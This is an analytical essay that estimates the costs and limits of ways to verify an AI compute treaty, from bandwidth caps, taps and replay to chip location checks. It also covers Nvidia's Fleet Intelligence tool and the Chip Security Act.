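Most of the cost of trusted set-up is staff. At half an hour per server, making repairs and installing monthly updates by hand would take 47 pairs of technicians. If signed updates were sent over the network instead, five pairs could handle the repairs, and the yearly total would fall to about $32 million. The estimate also includes $5 million for seals and cameras, and a one-time loss of 300 GPUs, which inspectors would destroy to look for hidden changes. It assumes that the technicians come to the owner's building. Moving the chips to neutral ground would cost about $150 million in lost use for each month they were out of service.

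A bandwidth cap needs a limiter on each rack. Cankaya prices the components of a tap at $5,000 for the programmable chip and $450 for each optical transceiver. At those prices, a limiter with one chip and two transceivers would cost $5,900, or $18 million for all the racks. Current sensors at an assumed $200 per GPU would add $20 million.

The table includes only ten pairs of technicians to record references and investigate alarms, which may be far too few. If each investigation took an hour, the 34 false alarms an hour from the earlier sample of 300 GPUs would require about 165 pairs and cost $83 million a year. A monitor would have to raise far fewer false alarms to be usable.

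The taps themselves are cheap. Cankaya estimates that taps at the outer boundary would cost $885,000 for a site with twice as many GPUs, even with 100 times the expected traffic. The table instead includes two taps for every 256 GPUs, which cost $4.6 million in total. The second tap is a spare. Without it, a failed tap would cut off 256 GPUs, at a cost of about $13,000 a day. Taps on the inner networks could add $8 million to $60 million if Cankaya's range of 0.2 to 1.5 per cent applies to this site.

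Stopping data from getting around the taps costs much more. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a combination of metal enclosures, filters on power lines, radio jammers and sensors that would limit hidden channels to a few kilobits a second. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or $14 million to $59 million for this site. The table uses the upper figure.

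MIRI estimates that these defences cost 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the hardware's value, but it assumes newer racks worth $4 million each. A rack of 32 H100s is worth about $1.3 million, so the same defences could cost up to 1.5 per cent of its value. The cost may be lower, because these older racks draw less power and could use smaller filters. Manufacturers make most of these filters to order by hand, so their price and delivery time are uncertain.

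A site that relies on a bandwidth cap has less need for the enclosures, because even a hidden channel of one megabit a second would add little to the 10 megabytes a second the cap already allows.

MIRI also suggests taking some racks apart, which can destroy them. Destroying ten a year would cost this owner $13 million. If 1 per cent of the racks hid illicit equipment, a sample of ten would include one of those racks only about 10 per cent of the time. Inspectors would do better to sample many cheap components that are good hiding places than a few complete racks.

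The replay servers, with 1 per cent of the site's computing power, add $40 million. Zero-knowledge proofs might be cheaper. The system overview cites zkLLM, a proof program that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day and would cost $2.6 million a year to rent. This is far less computation than the millionfold overhead in the informal experiment with tiny models would suggest. But zkLLM calculates in whole numbers, so, like the simplified model in that experiment, it doesn't match how ordinary GPUs calculate.

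### When a few per cent of output goes missing

Every 1 per cent of lost output costs the owner about $18 million a year, so short delays can cost more than the equipment. A daily 43-minute wipe would cost $55 million a year and bring the total for a cap with sensors to $93 million, which is above the looser target. A weekly wipe would cost $8 million, but a cheater would have a week to train before losing its progress.

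Reloading the model could take longer than wiping the memory. At 10 megabytes a second, loading Llama's 140 gigabytes would take almost four hours. A daily reload would lose the owner about 16 per cent of the data centre's output, or nearly $300 million a year. At one megabyte a second, loading would take 39 hours, so it would not finish before the next daily wipe. The separate store of permitted models would therefore need its own fast connection to the racks.

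In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) ran into this problem with a small prototype of two servers, each with two A100s. Text, image and video generation all stayed below one megabyte a second, but loading the model did not. Ordinary training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. When they switched to low-communication training, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take 28 hours to send at one megabyte a second. Their monitor was software on the owner's machines, so a treaty would need the external limiters priced above.

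The cost of replay depends on whether the owner can keep its ordinary kernels. If kernels with a fixed order slowed inference by 5 per cent, the owner would lose $92 million a year, and a 20 per cent slowdown would cost $368 million. Recording batch sizes would avoid most of this loss.

In the discussion under the system overview, a critic objected that the owner would have to freeze all its software, or check after every update that replay still worked. This could drive honest work as well as forbidden work to unmonitored chips. The author replied by citing the exact-replay results. The critic accepted them for inference but not for training, which this site may not do anyway.

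### How much should a check slow training?

As with the cable caps, the useful slowdown depends on how many chips are hidden elsewhere. Suppose a share *u* of all computing power is hidden and a check slows training on the rest by a factor of *s*. The state can then train at a fraction

*T = u + (1 − u) / s*

of the speed it could reach with every chip and no controls.

| Slowdown on monitored chips | 0.1% hidden | 1% hidden | 5% hidden |
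|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.1% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 20 times | 5.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| 100 times | 1.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.11% | 1.01% | 5.01% |

If 0.1 per cent of the chips are hidden, the monitored and hidden chips contribute about equally at the thousandfold target, so even a perfect check could only halve the total. With 1 per cent hidden, the contributions are equal at about a hundredfold, and with 5 per cent, at about twentyfold.

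The AI Futures Project estimates that China, starting a year before an agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (80 per cent interval, quoted in a comment on *additional research for plan a*). The project expects governments to be able to track down all but 1.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the scenario.

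The thousandfold target also assumes that one cheater controls all the world's monitored chips. A state with a quarter of them, and the same number of hidden chips (0.1 per cent of the world total), would reach the balance at about 250-fold.

A single site matters even less. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for the hidden chips is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, fifteen times the example site. If a cap slowed secret training at the site tenfold, the site would add the equivalent of 10,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of the state's hidden stock. But if the verifier accepted the same cap at 100 such sites, together they would add the equivalent of 1 million chips.

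A weakness of this argument is that the state may have no hidden chips. It could then train secretly only on the monitored chips, and every improvement in the check would reduce how much it could do. A verifier that sets a weak target because it expects hidden chips could give such a state its only opportunity for secret training.

A cap of 10 megabytes a second causes a tenfold slowdown, which is too little even if 5 per cent of the chips are hidden. A cap of one megabyte a second causes a ninetyfold slowdown, which would be nearly enough with 1 per cent hidden but far short of the target with 0.1 per cent. If 5 per cent are hidden, the verifier would gain more by finding those chips than by tightening the cap further.

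### The controls side by side

Asterisks mark entries that rest on calculation or assumption, with no measurement from a working site.

| Control | Use kept | Added cost per year | Secrets exposed | Time to deploy | Room for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown at the rack | None | $1.8 billion in lost use* | Almost none | Hours to days* | Open restart within days* |
| Trusted set-up | Agreed models and software | $53 million* | Software, and the weights of private models | About a month at the racks, once both sides agree on the software* | Flaws in the locks, altered hardware; amount unknown* |
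| Cap of 10 MB/s and sensors | Text and some images, little video | $38 million* | Little, apart from the recordings of declared work | Months* | Training about ten times slower, if the sensors miss it* |
| The same with daily wipes | About 97% of the above* | $93 million* | The same | Months* | Small changes to a permitted model* |
| Taps and sampled replay | Nearly all inference | $64 million or more* | Mostly hashes; sampled prompts enter a sealed facility | Months for outer taps, over a year for copper links inside* | A few thousand false requests, and secret work whose results stay inside* |

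The controls that let the site keep running differ in cost by less than the errors in these estimates. For example, sending updates over the network would be enough to make trusted set-up cheaper than a cap with sensors.

Deployment time could change the order much more. The target in the system overview is weeks or months. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could develop a demonstration tap in a few months, but that device would still need testing and mass production. If the agreement keeps the GPUs off until the verifier is satisfied, each month of waiting costs $153 million, more than all the equipment for taps and replay. A control ready in one month would save $1.7 billion compared with one that takes a year. The parties could avoid this loss by starting with trusted set-up and replacing it later.

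Shutdown becomes the cheapest choice only if permitted work is worth so little that a GPU rents for less than about 20 cents an hour, after counting the electricity that shutdown saves. For a GPU that produces 500 tokens a second, this is about 11 cents per million tokens. A ban on training could push prices down, because owners of chips that used to train models would compete for inference customers. Prices would fall furthest if every owner could serve only the same older public model.

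Valuable secrets could reverse the cost ranking in favour of taps. Suppose the owner serves a private model whose weights are worth $5 billion. If joint installation raised the chance of losing them by 1 percentage point a year, the expected loss would be $50 million a year, about equal to the full yearly cost of trusted set-up. For Llama, the expected loss would be zero because its weights are already public.

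## Which verification problems could justify software checks?

Cost estimates for the controls that keep a site running differ by less than their likely errors, so we can't choose between these controls on cost alone. We could still choose if circumstances ruled out the simpler ones, so it is worth drawing up the list of concrete properties requested in the December 2025 note.

### Five conditions

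A problem justifies a software check only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Continued use of the chips is valuable. Otherwise the owner can switch them off.
2. The owner can't give any trusted party the access it would need. Otherwise that party can install the software and lock it.
3. The property is precise enough for both sides to agree, from the same evidence, on whether the owner has violated it.
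4. The check covers all the memory and computing power that could help with the answers before the deadline.
5. Cheaper physical controls leave a gap that matters. If a cheater could do far more on hidden chips anyway, closing the gap achieves little.

The conditions on access and coverage are hard to meet together, because inspectors who can count the chips and trace every cable could usually install the software too. So a strict software check mainly suits an owner who will let inspectors see the outside of the servers but not what is on them. For example, a company with a secret model may well let a foreign inspector count its racks and watch an employee unplug a cable, but refuse to give the inspector a login.

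### How precise are the existing lists?

Baker and colleagues separate four claims, ranging from declarations being genuine to there being no secret data centres. These claims fit almost any agreement and help to expose missing evidence, but none is precise until the agreement defines a violation. Scher and Thiergart start from example policy goals and ask how to verify each one. They emphasise that better physical access can often replace technical methods that aren't ready, and some of their methods test simple physical facts, such as whether a site draws power.

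*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* instead gives examples of rules that governments might want:

- Developers keep their models' reasoning readable and don't build frontier models that reason in numbers instead of words.
- They report each AI system during and after training, and register hashes of its saved versions and training data.
- Nobody uses a system, even inside the company that made it, until it is on a permitted list.
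- Nobody uses AI for certain purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.
- Leading researchers and officials meet once or twice a year to share safety research.

The meetings need no technical check. Registering hashes relies almost entirely on cryptography, but a developer could leave a secret model unregistered. The rule about purposes is the vaguest, because two governments could read the same conversation and disagree about whether it was part of an influence campaign.

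The system overview argues that totals, such as the number of training operations or the share of computing spent on inference, would probably not be enough to enforce rules like these. It calls for evidence that identifies every *forward pass*, meaning each time a model processes an input. It argues that a system able to catch a permitted model doing forbidden work could also catch forbidden models and secret training. That is a reason to build one flexible system if the rules are likely to change. But enforcing a ban on training alone doesn't require knowing what each conversation was about, and the overview asks readers whether its goal is too ambitious.

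The properties below are narrower. The numbers and dates are examples.

| Case | Property to verify | Simplest adequate control |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | None of these 100,000 GPUs did any computing in March | Unplug and seal the racks |
| One public model at a few sites | These servers ran only the agreed software and the public Llama 3.3-70b weights | Joint installation |
| A public model on chips with many owners | No group of owners did more than 10²⁴ training operations | Move the chips to a few guarded sites |
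| Secret weights | Every reply came from the model whose hash the owner registered in January | Taps and sealed replay |
| Confidential prompts | Every reply came from the permitted model, and the verifier read no prompts | Joint installation |
| Models and code that change weekly | Every reply came from that week's registered version | Taps and sealed replay, if only the code changes |
| Exported chips that inspectors can't visit | These 1,000 GPUs stayed within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore | Timed location checks |

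### Idle chips and public models

Idle chips don't justify software checks, because the owner loses nothing more by unplugging them. A memory challenge could be useful for short idle periods, for example if an owner says half its servers do nothing at night and doesn't want to unplug them every evening. But a power meter on each rack would be simpler and would also detect work that needs little memory.

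A public model such as Llama running at a few sites does not justify software checks, because physical access is less of an obstacle. The owner has no secret weights to protect, so it has less reason to keep technicians away, and a few dozen pairs of technicians could maintain a large site. Software could easily add a test from outside, in which the verifier sends prompts as an ordinary customer and compares the replies with those from its own copy of the model. This would show that customers were getting Llama, but the owner could serve all of them honestly with some of its GPUs and train on the rest.

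The case for software checks is stronger when the chips are scattered. Suppose 2,000 owners have 50 H100s each. Staffing one guard post at each site around the clock would take 10,000 guards. At $250,000 each, they would cost $2.5 billion a year, more than the $1.84 billion that the 100,000 GPUs would earn in rent. An owner working alone would need nearly eight months to reach the draft treaty's training limit, but owners could train together over the internet using low-communication methods, and a government might order them to do so.

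Moving the chips to a few guarded sites is probably the simplest answer. If the move took two months, the lost use would cost about $300 million, roughly as much as guarding the 2,000 sites for six weeks. Many owners would object, and some need their chips nearby.

A verifier could send timed challenges over the internet at random hours to those who stay put. It couldn't rule out that another computer nearby was helping to answer them, so the challenges would not meet the coverage condition, but they could still help inspectors decide where to look. Inspectors who visited 20 sites a month would take more than eight years to visit all 2,000, so even an unreliable lead would be useful.

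### Secret weights and confidential prompts

An owner with secret weights has a good reason to refuse joint installation. If the agreement bans only large training runs, a bandwidth cap may be enough. If it permits only certain models, a cap can't show which model is running, so the verifier needs taps and replay in a sealed facility.

The system overview treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature. These proofs could keep the weights off the replay servers, some of which the rival may have built, but the system would still need the taps and guards.

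The need to keep prompts confidential is a weaker argument for software checks than it first appears. If the model is public and the software is locked, the verifier knows which model produces the replies without reading them. A bandwidth cap doesn't require anyone to read prompts either.

A rule about how people may use a model is harder to verify, because checking it requires reading the prompts. The two sides could agree on a program that looks for forbidden uses and run it on a random sample of conversations inside the sealed facility. The program would report only yes or no for each conversation, but a dishonest verifier might hide stolen text in those answers. With 3,200 conversations a day, the answers could carry at most 400 bytes a day, so stealing one average prompt of 5,400 tokens would take about 27 days. Giving a single answer for the whole day would cut the leak to one bit a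 day, but investigators wouldn't know which conversation had caused the alarm.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the program gave the right answer without revealing the prompt to the verifier's servers. This meets the access condition better than any other use of software at a site that inspectors can visit. It will fail on precision unless the governments agree on what the program should look for.

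### Software that changes every week

Joint installation suits a service that rarely changes. Updating all 12,500 servers at the example site by hand each week would take about 180 pairs of technicians and cost $90 million a year. Sending signed updates over the network would save most of that money, but both governments would still have to review every version before the owner could use it. If a review took three weeks, a company that released new software weekly would always be three versions behind.

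With replay, the owner can register a hash of a new version of the code and start using it the same day, without waiting. The verifier later replays a sample of replies with that version. Physical controls can't easily match this, because guards at the door can't tell which code is running.

This works well if only the code changes. The verifier can compare the hash of the weights from one week to the next, and any difference means someone has trained or replaced the model. If the agreement allowed small updates to the weights, the verifier would have to check something like "this week's weights came from last week's with fewer than 10²¹ operations", which would require replaying or proving the training itself. The experiments on exact replay covered only inference. Until someone shows that replay works for training too, the safest rule is to freeze the weights.

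### Chips that inspectors can't visit

Smugglers get around US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American inspectors can't enter Chinese data centres to look for the chips, and nobody there will let a trusted party install software, so this case easily meets the condition on access.

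A location check uses the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark can't be more than

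*d ≤ c × t / 2*

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, but a cautious verifier would use the full speed because radio links are faster than fibre.

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Greatest distance over ordinary fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
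| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a chip answers a signal from a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it isn't in Hainan. If it takes 50 milliseconds, it could be in Hainan or in Singapore on a slow connection. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can't seem nearer than it is. The verifier can therefore send many signals and use the fastest reply.

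GPS would be more precise than timing, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls. Timing doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location verification could also help honest owners show that they had not passed their chips on.

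A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's secret key was near the landmark at that moment. If a smuggler extracted the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the method "pure-software" because it needs no new hardware. But the evidence depends on a secret inside a machine that the owner controls, so the method isn't strictly a software check.

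The reply also doesn't show how anyone uses the chip. A GPU in Singapore could train a forbidden model all day and still pass every check. Its user could be a company in China that rents it over the internet, which is why TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) treats remote access as a separate problem. The US Commerce Department introduced new rules on remote access on 19 November 2026.

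Location checks would help verify a training ban mainly by letting the verifier keep track of chips. The fewer chips go missing, the more worthwhile it is to tighten controls on the rest.

### Could a strict software check do more?

A computational challenge might show that a certain amount of computing power was near the landmark, without relying on a secret key. The verifier could send a different calculation to each of 1,000 exported GPUs at the same moment and require all the answers before a deadline.

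The deadline would have to be exact, because every millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. The matrix puzzle that Monfared and colleagues ran on an H100 took 2.3 seconds. Even if the verifier knew how long the puzzle should take to within 1 per cent, that 23-millisecond margin would leave the distance uncertain by almost 3,500 kilometres. A location test would need a calculation that takes a few milliseconds, with almost no variation.

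A bigger obstacle is that other machines could answer the challenges. A friendly cloud company in Singapore could use 1,000 of its own GPUs to answer while the exported ones worked in China. If each challenge lasted only a few seconds, the company would lose almost no computing time. The verifier could prevent this by challenging every suitable GPU in the region at once, but it would first need a list of those GPUs and their owners' agreement. This case therefore fails on coverage, even though it best meets the condition on access.

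CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends signed, timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It finds that the timing method scales better than inspections to large numbers of chips, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Where inspectors can't go, a government could still respond to a missing chip by refusing to sell its buyer more chips.

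The two reports also differ on cost. IAPS expected a system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET called the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that tracking doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. CSET partly answers the objection about moving chips. It would make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, and have an independent organisation run the landmarks.

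### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool that could do some of this. By December 2025 it had demonstrated the software privately. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software estimated a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia released the tool, Fleet Intelligence, for general use in May 2026. According to Nvidia (2026), the customer installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends readings such as power, temperature and memory activity to Nvidia's cloud service. The tool can also verify the chip's firmware, although according to TecnoAndroid this kind of attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which are newer than the H100.

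At first, customers could choose whether to use Nvidia's tracking software. By early November, Nvidia reportedly required it of Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official cloud partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that it would keep checking chips at customers' sites. Nvidia has not published a timetable or explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for companies that refuse.

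The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require some form of tracking. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass that bill, as they have done every year for half a century.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The Act would allow different methods, such as timed replies or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), writing as a layperson in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move smuggled chips before the auditors arrive.

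The Act also wouldn't let anyone switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong place. The Center for AI Safety supports the bill and says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids "kill switches", but the text it quotes says only that the Act doesn't require them. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, plans to propose next year that every advanced processor must verify a licence before it can connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That would control use as well as location, but only for chips whose owners couldn't bypass the licence check.

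### The argument for retrofitting

Advocates of software checks mostly argue that they could be deployed quickly. The system overview aims for a system that engineers can add to existing hardware within weeks or months, because new chips take years to develop and nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden changes.

Nvidia's experience partly supports them. The company went from private demonstrations to general release in about five months. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing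 in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. So industry claims that a check is impossible deserve some suspicion.

However, getting everyone to use software takes longer than releasing it. More than six months after general release, the GPUs covered by Fleet Intelligence equalled about 0.5 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, a total that includes other companies' chips. A treaty could force owners to install the software, but it would also need software that works against a government with full control of the machines, which is much harder than helping willing customers manage their GPUs.

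### The argument over secrecy

Advocates also say that software can verify use without exposing secrets, which is true of some designs. A timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is, and a hash reveals almost nothing about the file behind it. Fleet Intelligence reveals more, because its readings are similar to those Rahman and Tajdari used to tell training from other work.

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. For export controls, only the US government has to trust the evidence. Under a treaty, China would have to accept an American company's software and keys, or find a check that doesn't need them.

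The system overview sets a very strict standard, under which each side should distrust any processor it didn't make at home and any foreign software that nobody can mathematically prove correct. By that standard, joint installation on Nvidia servers is unsafe for China however carefully the technicians work, because the chips and firmware are American. This is a good argument for checking results from outside. The standard also means that a country without its own chip industry would have no replay servers it could trust.

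### What is left for software to do?

Sceptics reply that the workable designs already need people and equipment at the site. The system overview agrees on this point, since it makes physical security a prerequisite and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will be necessary for the foreseeable future. Once guards control the doors and inspectors have checked the cables, the verifier can add a bandwidth cap without running software checks on the GPUs.

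Advocates' best argument for software checks is that they change how much access inspectors need. For example, an owner with trade secrets might let inspectors check the cables and taps but not read its code.

That answer is convincing when the agreement depends on which model is running or how people use it, since inspectors can't learn either from a cap. It is less convincing for a simple ban on large training runs, where software has to do better than a cap combined with regular memory wipes. Inspectors might be able to wipe the memory just by cutting the power.
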